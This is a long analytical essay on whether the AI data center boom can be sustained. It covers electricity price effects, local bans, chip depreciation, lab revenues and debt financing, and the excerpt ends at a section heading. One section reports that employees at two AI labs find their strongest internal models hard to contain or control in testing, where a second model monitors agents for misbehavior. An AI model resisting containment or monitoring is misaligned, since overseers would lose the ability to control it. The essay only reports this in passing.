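Part of the disagreement comes from where developers choose to build. If they prefer places with cheap power and spare capacity, a simple comparison makes data centers look harmless. Scalera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using the fiber-optic network that existed before the AI boom, which attracts data centers but should otherwise have little to do with recent changes in power prices. The approach is sensible, but places with good fiber also tend to be growing for other reasons.

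The studies also cover different periods. EPRI's ends in 2024, before most of the largest AI sites opened. The Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate covers an extra year but is still small, at $1.70 per MWh. That is 4% of the total rise at those utilities and less than 1% of the current average price. It adds $1.70 to the monthly bill of a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found a discernible increase only from colocation centers, which rent space to other firms, and not from sites belonging to the big technology companies. But Scalera and colleagues found a clear increase from a single hyperscale site. The two studies may be describing different kinds of sites, since "hyperscale" can refer to a site's size as well as its owner.

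Data centers probably explain a small part of the national rise in electricity prices so far, and a larger part in a few places. Kury (2026), in *Data centers have already hiked electricity prices on the public*, puts the cost to the public at $23 billion. That is noticeable next to the more than $500 billion Americans spend on electricity each year, but too small to account for a 32% increase.

Electricity prices look likely to rise further over the next few years. In PJM, the largest American grid, wholesale prices rose 76% in a year, from about $78 to $137 per MWh, according to LSE. Goldman Sachs projects that the buildout will raise electricity costs by 6% in 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*. Without new power plants, wholesale prices in Texas, Virginia and the Carolinas could rise 20%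 to 40%, according to HEC Paris' *AI Data Centers Amplify Grid and Energy Price Risks* (2026).

Opposition to data centers could keep growing even where they pay their full share of electricity costs, because voters see their whole bill and not the part that data centers caused. Household electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose more than twice as fast in 2025, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026).

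It is often hard to find out whether they do, because many contracts between utilities and technology companies are confidential. Two Harvard researchers found this when they examined nearly 50 regulatory cases, according to Floodlight's *Power for data centers could come at ‘staggering’ cost to consumers*. When Entergy Louisiana asked to build 2,250 MW of gas plants for Meta, Meta took no part in the case. Households may also lack an advocate. According to the University of Florida, many states have an official who represents electricity customers, but the law may forbid that official to favor one group of customers over another when regulators divide up the costs.

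### How much of the plan is at risk

Dan Ives, who is usually optimistic about technology companies, cut his forecast two days after the election, as their shares fell sharply. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he expects at least 10% of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centers planned in the United States to disappear, and up to 20% to face a much longer regulatory process. He still expects big technology companies' capital spending to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, but now thinks its growth will peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

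Other estimates are much larger. MacCarthy and Klaus cite Kedrosky's estimate that 41% of planned capacity is in states that back a pause, and Bloomberg's that about half of proposed additions are vulnerable to stricter local scrutiny.

These figures are compatible, because Ives estimates how many projects will fail and the others estimate how many could fail. If half of all planned capacity is vulnerable and a fifth of that half is never built, the loss is 10%. Ives also counts sites, while Kedrosky counts capacity. Losing a hundred sites could remove little capacity if they are small suburban projects, or a great deal if they include several gigawatt-scale campuses in Texas.

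Some of the lost projects are probably just duplicate applications. Cancellations also began well before November. According to a RealClearWire opinion article (2026), more projects failed in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

At first, delays can reduce construction more than cancellations do. Suppose developers plan to open 25 GW a year for four years, but never build 10% of that capacity and open another 20% two years late.

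| Year | Planned | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 GW | 17.5 GW |
| 2 | 25 GW | 17.5 GW |
| 3 | 25 GW | 22.5 GW |
| 4 | 25 GW | 22.5 GW |
| 5 | 0 | 5 GW |
| 6 | 0 | 5 GW |

The industry ultimately loses only a tenth of its capacity, but openings are 30% below plan for two years. If Ives's figures apply to capacity as well as to sites, the first of those years would probably be 2028, because most sites due in 2027 are already under construction.

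### The industry's answers

Paying is the easiest concession for developers to offer. In March 2026, leading technology companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House's request, promising to secure new generating capacity for their data centers and pay the full cost of grid upgrades. Ferriani and Gazzani note that such commitments aren't binding. In January, the Trump administration had also urged PJM to hold an auction in which technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts for new power plants. Microsoft has promised not to seek property tax breaks or let its sites raise electricity rates, according to AEI, a conservative think tank.

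The companies can afford this, since even expensive on-site power costs far less than the rent they would lose by opening a year late.

Regulators can turn such promises into rules, for example by setting a minimum bill that a data center must pay even if it uses less power than it requested. Since 2025, the utility AEP Ohio has charged large new data centers for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. Requests for power in its territory then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Developers with real plans stayed in the queue, so a rule like this may speed up construction for them.

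However, financial benefits do not address noise, lost farmland or dislike of AI itself, so a town with these objections may reject even a data center that would lower its electricity bills.

Companies could also build abroad. The day after the election, Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that building in the United States was "going to be harder" and that every hyperscaler was considering other countries. She had a reason to say so, since the threat of leaving might make state legislators more lenient. But Ireland has halted new grid connections in some areas and requires new data centers to supply their own generation and storage, and the Netherlands and Singapore have adopted similar limits. The United States has about half of the world's data center capacity, so other countries could replace a tenth of its planned sites more easily than a third.

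The industry would gain most from federal preemption, in which Congress overrides state or local law. One precedent is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which lets towns decide where cell towers go but doesn't let them ban wireless service. A similar law for data centers would undo most of November's local bans.

A federal law overriding state rules on data centers looks unlikely for now. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 asked for a law to override many state rules on AI, but it left out data center infrastructure, apart from general permit reforms. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress. Senator Ed Markey says technology executives will need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Subpoenas don't stop construction, but they could make confidential power contracts public.

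### When labs hold back their best models

AI labs could also slow the buildout themselves. On November 24, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two labs no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both labs have found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

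These are the views of employees, and neither lab has announced a halt. But the labs' own statements suggest that delays are a real possibility, and a delay would increase demand for computing in one way and reduce it in another.

Suppose a lab has leased chips for $1 billion a month to serve a new model that would bring in an extra $2 billion a month. If it holds the model back for six months, it loses $12 billion of revenue and still owes $6 billion for the chips.

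A lab that doesn't release a model can still keep its chips busy. Its researchers can use the model internally, which may speed up their work, and run many more safety tests. Testing an agent means having it attempt long tasks repeatedly, often while a second model checks its actions for misbehavior. The lab may use as much computing power as it would have used to serve paying customers, but its investors have to pay for all of it.

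A delay of a few months therefore changes who pays for the chips more than how many the lab needs. A longer delay is more dangerous for builders because the lab may be unable to raise money for its next lease. If only one lab holds back, its customers can go to a competitor, which then needs more chips. Total demand would fall mainly if all the leading labs held back at the same time.

A ban on large training runs would free few chips directly, because final runs use little of a lab's computing. It would reduce demand for chips more by leading labs to abandon research and by preventing better models from attracting new customers. On the earlier estimates, with a price elasticity of one, demand at unchanged prices has to grow about 1.6-fold a year just to keep chip deliveries at their current level. Without new frontier models, nearly all of that growth would have to come from people finding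 more uses for existing ones. Such growth could last a year or two, since many companies have barely begun to use the models already available.

### How the growth of building could end

In one version of this scenario, Texas passes a moratorium on new data centers in 2027, and Ohio and Georgia follow. Developers look for sites in other states, but they go to the back of the queue for grid connections there. Chips keep arriving, some go into storage, and the big companies cut their orders for 2028. Customers still want more computing, so rents rise and the owners of existing data centers earn much more.

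In another scenario, a serious accident or an alarming test result leads governments, or the labs themselves, to halt frontier training. Data centers keep serving existing models, but labs have little reason to sign new leases. Rents then fall as companies receive the capacity they ordered before the halt. A halt would do more lasting damage to builders than a moratorium because it would reduce demand for computing, which developers can't fix by moving a data center to another state.

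Neither version looks likely in full. A moratorium in Texas would have to pass the state Senate, which Ballotpedia doesn't list among the chambers that changed party control. A federal halt would probably need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. A mix of local refusals, higher charges and late releases is much more likely, and would slow the growth of building without ending it.

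The Texas legislature meets from January 12 to the end of May 2027, and its next regular session isn't until 2029. A bill to pause data center construction would be the most important one to watch, ahead of any change to the tax exemption. Two smaller votes come sooner. Hollis, Maine, votes on a 180-day moratorium on December 8, and Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on whether to ban data centers of 25 MW or more.

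California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need approval to train or release a model. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer operations than that. A federal bill that required a license before training, or before internal use, would threaten the demand for chips much more. The EU's AI Act already goes further than California's law by letting the European Commission restrict or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk across the EU.

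## Whether revenue can repay the spending before the chips age

A data center that gets its permits, power and chips still has to earn back what it cost. The building may last 20 years, but most of the money goes into chips, and newer designs start to outclass them within a year or two. Whether the owner makes a profit depends largely on how long customers keep paying to use the older chips.

### What a trillion dollars has to earn

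Worldwide spending on AI infrastructure is now close to $1 trillion a year. To estimate the revenue needed to repay it, we can assume, as in the earlier gigawatt example, that 60% buys chips, 40% buys buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, and investors require a 10% return. This split is illustrative. In Epoch AI's cost figures, servers and networking account for 68% of spending, which would raise the estimate by about 6%.

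By the same repayment formula, chips that last five years have to earn

$600 billion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) = $158 billion a year.

Part of each payment is the investors' 10% return on the money they haven't yet got back, and the rest repays them.

| Year | Still to recover (billions) | Return at 10% | Payment | Left at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $600 | $60 | $158 | $502 |
| 2 | $502 | $50 | $158 | $394 |
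| 3 | $394 | $39 | $158 | $275 |
| 4 | $275 | $27 | $158 | $144 |
| 5 | $144 | $14 | $158 | $0 |

If nobody wanted the chips after the third year, investors would still be missing $275 billion.

The same formula over 20 years gives $47 billion a year for the buildings and power equipment. The whole investment therefore has to bring in about $205 billion a year after running costs. Electricity adds roughly $22 billion a year, since $1 trillion buys about 31 GW at the prices used earlier.

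| Assumption | Needed each year, after running costs |
|---|---|
| Chips last seven years | $170 billion |
| Chips last five years | $205 billion |
| Chips last three years | $288 billion |
| Chips last five years, but buildings last only ten | $223 billion |
| Chips last five years, but investors want 15% | $243 billion |

Losing two years of chip life costs the owner more than twice as much as a rise in the required return from 10% to 15%. The buildings could also become outdated. Lee and Greenbaum report that some data centers designed less than two years ago may lack the power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

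Equal payments are also a generous assumption, because rents normally fall as chips age. If earnings fell by 20% a year, the chips would have to bring in $226 billion in the first year to repay the same $600 billion.

These requirements add up as companies keep building. After five years of spending $1 trillion a year, owners would need to take in about $1.03 trillion a year. That is close to the $1 trillion that Baker calls the bare minimum for OpenAI and Anthropic, although data centers have many other users.

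### How long chips last in the accounts

Depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its useful life. If a company buys $600 billion of chips, depreciating them over six years reduces reported profit by $100 billion a year, and depreciating them over three reduces it by $200 billion a year. The company has paid the same cash either way, so assuming a longer life raises early reported profits without improving the investment.

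Microsoft and Alphabet lengthened the accounting life of their servers from four years to six in 2022 and 2023. In January 2025, Meta lengthened its servers' life to five and a half years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by $2.9 billion. That same month, Amazon shortened the life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. CoreWeave uses a six-year life.

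Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, thinks the big technology companies assume far too long a life for their AI chips. In November 2025 he estimated the chips' useful life at two to three years and predicted that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. According to Lee and Greenbaum, many analysts share the general worry because Nvidia now releases a new design every year.

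For example, if a company buys a chip for $50,000 and depreciates it over five years, the chip is still on the books at $20,000 after three years. If it has become uneconomic to run by then, the company has to write off the $20,000 at once, and it will have overstated its profit in the first three years.

Nvidia replied to Burry that customers still keep its A100 chips, launched in 2020, busy and earning money. Frontier labs want the newest hardware for training, but smaller models and less urgent work can run on older chips. An owner can therefore use a chip for frontier work first and rent it out more cheaply later. In May, Lee and Greenbaum thought rents for A100s and H100s were high enough to imply a useful life of five to more than six years. They couldn't tell whether those rents reflected the chips' lasting value or only the shortage.

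### What old chips rent for

Rents for AI chips have risen after earlier cuts. In June 2025, Amazon cut the price of renting some of its Nvidia machines, including those with H100s, by up to 45%. In the third quarter of 2026, rents for chips from the A100 and H100 generations rose by 30% to 50% from the previous quarter, according to *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026). Oracle renewed expiring contracts at a 20% premium and had 97.9% of its GPUs in use.

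CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, reportedly expects the company to earn more in 2027 from Nvidia chips it bought four years ago than in any year so far. He has an incentive to sound confident, since CoreWeave plans to borrow at least another $4 billion. But Burry's three-year estimate of chip life is too short for chips bought in 2022, which have continued to generate revenue through a fourth year.

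It could still prove right for chips bought in 2026. Epoch AI puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 49% a year, which makes a given amount of computing on new hardware about a third cheaper annually. If anyone could buy new chips freely, rents on old ones should fall at about that rate, because customers would have little reason to pay more for the same work on an older machine.

A site starting at the earlier rent of $10 billion a year per gigawatt of total power would cover the costs of its chips, electricity and share of the building over five years if rents fell by no more than 18% a year. If they fell by 33% a year, it would recover only about 77% of those costs. A long contract protects the owner from falling rents as long as the tenant can pay.

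Software can extend a chip's working life by getting more work out of it. Four Microsoft researchers describe one method in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026). They sort requests by prompt length and run each group on separate machines, so short requests don't get stuck behind long ones. During one busy hour of real traffic, this roughly halved the number of GPUs needed.

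Such a gain helps an owner most when competitors don't have it. Once they do, competition lowers token prices, and St. Amant and colleagues warn that costs must fall as fast as prices to preserve the return. Cutting costs that quickly is hard for an owner whose main cost is hardware it has already bought.

The evidence from 2026 therefore supports long useful lives for chips bought before the shortage. It is weaker evidence for chips bought today, which will reach their third and fourth years in 2029 and 2030, after many of the new chip and memory factories have opened.

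### What customers pay the labs

The prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and its later amendments show a frontier lab's finances in unusual detail. The figures below come from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
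| Growth from the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

A year earlier, Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.4 billion. Its adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit, even after counting stock-based pay.

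Anthropic blames the loss mainly on compute it bought under short-term commitments, which costs much more than compute under its long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the quarter. The shortage that lets owners raise the rent on old chips thus reduces the profit of a lab that has to rent them. Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own as it becomes available, and those owners would then lose a very good customer.

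Anthropic's more recent figure is a run rate of $81 billion a year at the end of October. The company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. One busy month can therefore raise the figure. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to only $68 billion a year, though it covers an earlier period.

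Ehsan calculates that the run rate rose 14% in October. Three months at that pace would bring 48% growth, almost exactly the third quarter's rate, so growth didn't slow further that month. Anthropic still warns investors that growth will slow, possibly sharply. Most of its revenue comes from token use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and customers can cut their token use quickly.

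OpenAI's recent growth looks much weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before, but OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. In the third quarter it reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

In September, many news reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios later explained that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Adding the lower figure of $50 billion for OpenAI to Anthropic's $81 billion therefore mixes two methods. By Anthropic's method, the two labs' sales total about $150 billion a year.

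Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. If these commitments fell due evenly over seven years, it would owe $128 billion a year, more than three times what Epoch AI estimates it now spends on compute. It has some time to increase its revenue to meet them. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026.

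### Counting each dollar once

If a user pays a lab $100 and the lab pays a cloud company $60 for compute, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but only $100 came from the user. If the lab instead pays the cloud company $150, the extra $50 comes from the lab's investors. The cloud company's accounts look the same whether the lab pays with customers' money or investors' money.

OpenAI's third-quarter figures imply adjusted costs of about $21 billion, and its customers covered a little under half of them. Anthropic's customers covered nearly all of its costs. Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic, and Ehsan points out that some of the money they invest returns to them when Anthropic buys their cloud services.

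The large cloud businesses are growing quickly. Google Cloud, for example, doubled its revenue and tripled its operating income to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Growth from a year earlier | Added quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | $13 billion |
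| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | $11 billion |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | $16 billion |
| Total | $109.9 billion | 56% | $39 billion |

Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic's quarterly compute costs rose by about $7.5 billion over the same year. Even if all of that went to these three clouds, it would explain only about a fifth of their added revenue. OpenAI accounts for another part, but a lot of the growth probably also came from ordinary companies.

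The added cloud revenue comes to nearly $160 billion a year. If each $1 trillion of spending has to earn $205 billion a year, the $410 billion that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent in 2025 has to earn $84 billion a year, and the roughly $730 billion for 2026 has to earn another $150 billion. The added revenue could therefore cover the amount needed for 2025 and about half of the amount needed for 2026. This comparison is rough, because cloud revenue includes ordinary computing and is counted before running costs, while the spending includes Amazon's warehouses and the data centers Meta uses itself. Still, it suggests that revenue isn't hopelessly far below what the spending requires.

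Cash is further behind than revenue, because the companies pay for chips before renting them out. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the same quarter.

Order backlogs suggest more growth. Microsoft's rose 73% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Google's figure is less certain because the 3.7 trillion in the headline of 王's *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (2026) is apparently in yuan.

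| Company | Order backlog |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | $677 billion |
| Oracle | $664 billion |
| Amazon (AWS) | $578 billion |
| Google | a little over $500 billion |
| CoreWeave | $132.5 billion |

The backlogs total about $2.6 trillion, but that includes some orders twice. When Microsoft rents computers from CoreWeave to serve a customer, the same work appears in both companies' backlogs. Microsoft's figure also includes ordinary business software. Anthropic's commitments alone equal about a third of the total, though part of that money is for its own data centers. A large share of the backlog therefore depends on the future revenue of two labs.

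### Gartner's missing trillions

Gartner (2026) warned in October that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by the end of 2030. MacCarthy and Klaus summarize its forecast as $7 trillion of spending and $3.6 trillion of related revenue. They think share prices probably fell in November more because investors recognized overinvestment in AI than because they feared regulation.

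Gibson (2026) reports in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 through 2030. To cover that spending, the financing costs and a 12% return, data center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030. Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of business and consumer AI revenue that it can attribute to the data centers, which leaves a gap of $4.9 trillion.

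A data center that opens in 2030 will have earned little by the end of that year, yet Gartner's comparison seems to count its whole cost against those few months of revenue. To show how much this matters, the table spreads the $6 trillion over four years, with annual spending rising steadily to almost $2 trillion, and assumes that each year's purchases start earning the next year. The last column shows what assets bought since 2026 have to earn if chips last five years and investors require a 10% return.

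| Year | Spending | Needed that year, after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.00 trillion | $0 |
| 2027 | $1.15 trillion | $0.21 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.35 trillion | $0.44 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.60 trillion | $0.72 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.90 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| 2031 | | $1.44 trillion |

A sound investment of $7 trillion would have brought in only $2.4 trillion by the end of 2030. Using Gartner's 12% return and adding electricity and the assets bought in 2025 raises that to about $3.4 trillion, still slightly less than the $3.6 trillion Gartner forecasts. Most of the $4.9 trillion gap therefore seems to come from the cutoff date. Gartner thinks owners could reach the 12% return at the end of 2032 at the earliest.

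But owners may not receive the whole $3.6 trillion. Gartner expects companies that own significant infrastructure to earn less than half of all AI revenue. Other companies pay them for compute but keep some of the revenue. If owners received 60%, they would get about $2.2 trillion and fall $1.2 trillion short.

Another account of the forecast suggests a much smaller share for the owners. *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports total AI revenue of $4.4 trillion, with no more than 30% of it booked against the infrastructure. That would be at most about $1.3 trillion, which is hard to reconcile with $3.6 trillion.

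Some of Gartner's revenue estimates also look low. It expects customers worldwide to spend $66 billion renting AI computing from cloud providers in 2027. Oracle's cloud infrastructure business and CoreWeave together already take in $44 billion a year, and each has more than doubled in the past year. Not all of Oracle's sales are for AI, and Gartner may define the market narrowly, but its forecast leaves surprisingly little for other providers.

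Cooter (2026) reports in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030* that the consulting firm Bain recently found a similar mismatch between spending and revenue. Gartner's strongest point is about the years after 2030. On the schedule above, owners need $1.44 trillion in 2031 even if they stop building, and some of the chips they are counting on will be five years old.

### How fast revenue would have to grow

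Stephanie Link of the investment firm Hightower told CNBC in November that spending through 2030 might total $3 trillion or $4 trillion instead of $7 trillion. The table shows how fast the two labs' $150 billion of sales would have to grow each year for five years to repay a sum in the middle of her range and two larger sums. It assumes that data center owners receive 60% of what users pay for AI, close to the share of revenue that Anthropic now spends on compute.

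| Spending, 2026–2030 | Owners need in 2031 | Growth if AI sales pay for all of it | Growth if they pay for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.5 trillion | $0.72 trillion | 52% a year | 32% a year |
| $5 trillion | $1.03 trillion | 63% a year | 42% a year |
| $7 trillion | $1.44 trillion | 74% a year | 52% a year |

The last column is probably more realistic, since data centers also serve advertising, search and other cloud customers. Google's search business grew 12% in the past year and brings in about $63 billion a quarter. AI may have contributed to some of that growth, even though search users don't pay for tokens.

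These growth rates are far below recent rates. The two labs' combined third-quarter revenue was more than five times that of a year earlier. But a company with $5 billion in revenue can find new customers much more easily than one with $500 billion. In the middle row, users would be spending $1.7 trillion a year by 2031 if AI sales had to pay for everything. That is nearly seven times what Google now earns from search.

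Investors in Anthropic are betting on similar growth. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that to justify a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic needs revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins of 40% to 50%. Reaching that revenue from October's run rate would require growth of 44% to 54% a year for four years. PitchBook estimated that the gross margin was already about 44% in the second quarter, so the remaining uncertainty is growth.

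### Whether users gain enough to keep paying

Customers are spending more. The number paying Anthropic at least $100,000 annually rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900 in a year, according to Ehsan. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Microsoft Copilot customers who pay by use grew more than 75% in one quarter, and that the use of paid credits for AI agents on GitHub, Microsoft's site for programmers, more than doubled.

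Payment by use is better evidence of value than a yearly subscription, which a company may keep paying out of habit. But Microsoft gives its growth rates without dollar figures, and the growth may be from a small base. Companies also pay for the tokens they use in experiments, including those that fail.

Evidence of benefits to whole companies or economies is weaker. OpenAI research found no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, according to an August Fortune report that Hong links to. This doesn't prove that AI has no effect, since struggling companies may adopt it to save money, but a large, widespread gain should be easier to find.

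MacCarthy and Klaus quote the Bank of England's November estimate of 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. If that applied to the whole world, which produces about $120 trillion a year, the gains over the nearly eight years from early 2024 to the end of 2031 would add up to between 0.8% and 1.6% of output, or roughly $1 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year.

Even at the top of the range, users would therefore have to spend almost their entire gain to pay the $1.7 trillion in the previous example. Few customers would reorganize their work on those terms. If AI sales had to pay for only half of the infrastructure, users would spend about $860 billion and could keep roughly half of the gain at the top of the range, but very little at the bottom.

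This test is too strict for three reasons. National accounts miss much of what people gain from using AI at home, and people will pay for some of those gains. Companies can also pay for AI by spending less on other software or advertising, without increasing their output. And AI's yearly contribution should rise as companies adopt newer models. If that contribution were still 0.1 to 0.2 points in 2028, a $7 trillion buildout would be very hard to justify.

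### If the revenue falls short

Revenue could fall short even if the use of AI keeps growing. If the labs' sales grow by 30% a year, which would be very fast in most industries, they would reach about $560 billion in 2031, and $334 billion of that would go to data center owners. After $5 trillion of spending, with AI sales paying for half, the owners would need $513 billion. They would receive about two thirds of that.

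Builders would notice the shortfall long before 2031. In 2028, labs would find that they had leased more compute than their customers were paying for. They would first stop buying short-term compute, then try to delay or renegotiate the long contracts. New customers could choose among half-empty data centers, so rents would begin to fall by roughly a third a year, the normal rate as chips improve. Customers moving to cheaper models would make the shortfall worse.

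A company that had been depreciating its chips over six years would then have to shorten that period or write the chips down, and either would reduce reported profit while sales were disappointing. The hyperscalers could bear this better than the neoclouds. Gartner expects more than 80% of neoclouds to stop operating as independent companies by 2030.

If cloud companies had unused chips, they would cut capital spending well before those chips stopped working. A company with unused H100s has no reason to order their successors unless the new chips save enough electricity or attract customers who would pay more. Orders for replacement chips, which normally keep suppliers busy when growth slows, would then fall along with orders for new sites.

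Falling rents for A100s and H100s should be the earliest warning, since labs can drop short-term compute within months but must keep paying for long contracts for years. If rents fell just as a lot of new capacity opened, the cause could be extra supply or weaker demand. If the labs' sales growth also fell below about 40% a year, owners would have good reason to doubt that the chips they are ordering now will pay for themselves.

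## Whether lenders and shareholders will keep paying for it

A data center's owner needs money for chips and buildings before any rent comes in. For most of the boom, the hyperscalers used their own profits, but in 2026 those profits no longer covered the cost.

### From profits to debt

Alphabet's operations brought in about $42 billion in the third quarter, $9.1 billion less than its capital spending. Most of the other hyperscalers are in the same position.

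The Federal Reserve (the Fed), America's central bank, examined the change in its November *Financial Stability Report*. The hyperscalers' strong cash flow had limited their need to borrow, at least until this year, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, gives the Fed's figures for borrowing tied to advanced computing:

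| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New debt | $130 billion | more than $680 billion by October |
| Share of new investment-grade debt outside finance | less than 6% | about 31% |

The Fed puts outstanding public debt for advanced computing at more than $1.1 trillion. It can measure private credit only less accurately. Private credit consists of loans from investment funds and other nonbank lenders.

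Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, had described this shift in a January bulletin, *Financing the AI boom: from cash flows to debt*. They found that private credit to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to more than $200 billion. Lenders charged these companies about as much as they charged other borrowers, while shareholders paid prices that only extraordinary growth would justify. The economists concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits.

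A company that relies on borrowing to build data centers, rather than on its own profits, needs lenders to agree every time it raises money. Lenders can change their minds in much less time than it takes to finish a data center.

### A data center that Meta uses but mostly doesn't own

Some of the new debt belongs to companies that exist only to own a data center. The best-known example is Hyperion, Meta's $27 billion site in Louisiana. Meta announced the terms in October 2025, and they work like this:

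1. Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a joint venture to own the site. Blue Owl's funds hold 80% and Meta holds 20%.
2. Investors buy bonds that fund the project. They accepted a yield of 6.58%, and the bonds had a rating of A+, well within investment grade.
3. The money pays for buildings, power, cooling and network connections.
4. Meta rents the finished site for four years, with options to extend, and its rent goes towards paying the bondholders.
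5. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years of operation, it may have to compensate the venture, up to a cap, for a fall in the site's value.

Because Blue Owl's funds own most of the venture, the debt doesn't appear on Meta's balance sheet. The lease doesn't appear at first either, since American accounting rules don't count a lease as a liability until the tenant can use the property. Once Meta moves in, it may have to record only the first four years' rent as a liability.

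The bondholders are still relying on Meta. If, for example, the agreed value is $20 billion when Meta leaves and the site would sell for only $12 billion, Meta would owe up to $8 billion. Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for AI was weak, which is also when a used data center would sell for the least. The guarantee is therefore likely to cost Meta the most when its other AI investments are also doing badly.

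If bonds cover the whole $27 billion, interest comes to about $1.8 billion a year. Each percentage point above what Meta would pay on its own bonds costs $270 million a year. In return, Meta gets the right to leave and reports less debt. Companies describe such commitments in the notes to their accounts, but an investor who looks only at reported debt will miss most of them.

### Three trillion or four

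The Fed put the total of these commitments at more than $3 trillion, and the European Central Bank (ECB) put it at more than $4 trillion as of the second quarter of 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*.

The Fed's total covers Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It includes more than $1 trillion of signed leases that haven't started. The other $2 trillion or more consists of take-or-pay contracts, which oblige a customer to pay for what it ordered whether or not it uses it, and guarantees like Meta's.

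The ECB counted the same seven companies plus Anthropic. Anthropic later reported about $895 billion of commitments, so including it could explain most of the difference. The two banks also used different methods, and neither has published a reconciliation of the two figures.

Adding Anthropic makes the total more complete but, as with the order backlogs, probably counts some data centers twice. If Anthropic pays Microsoft for computers, Microsoft can use that money to rent the data center that houses them.

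The companies' ordinary debt is much smaller, at just over $800 billion for the Fed's seven companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). But the Fed warns against comparing the two figures directly, because the commitments are maximum amounts that fall due over many years. If $3 trillion fell due evenly over 15 years, the companies would owe $200 billion a year. At an interest rate of 6%, those payments would be worth about $1.9 trillion today, which is still more than twice the companies' reported debt. EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026) also reports that the commitments have grown faster than the debt.

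### When suppliers fund their customers

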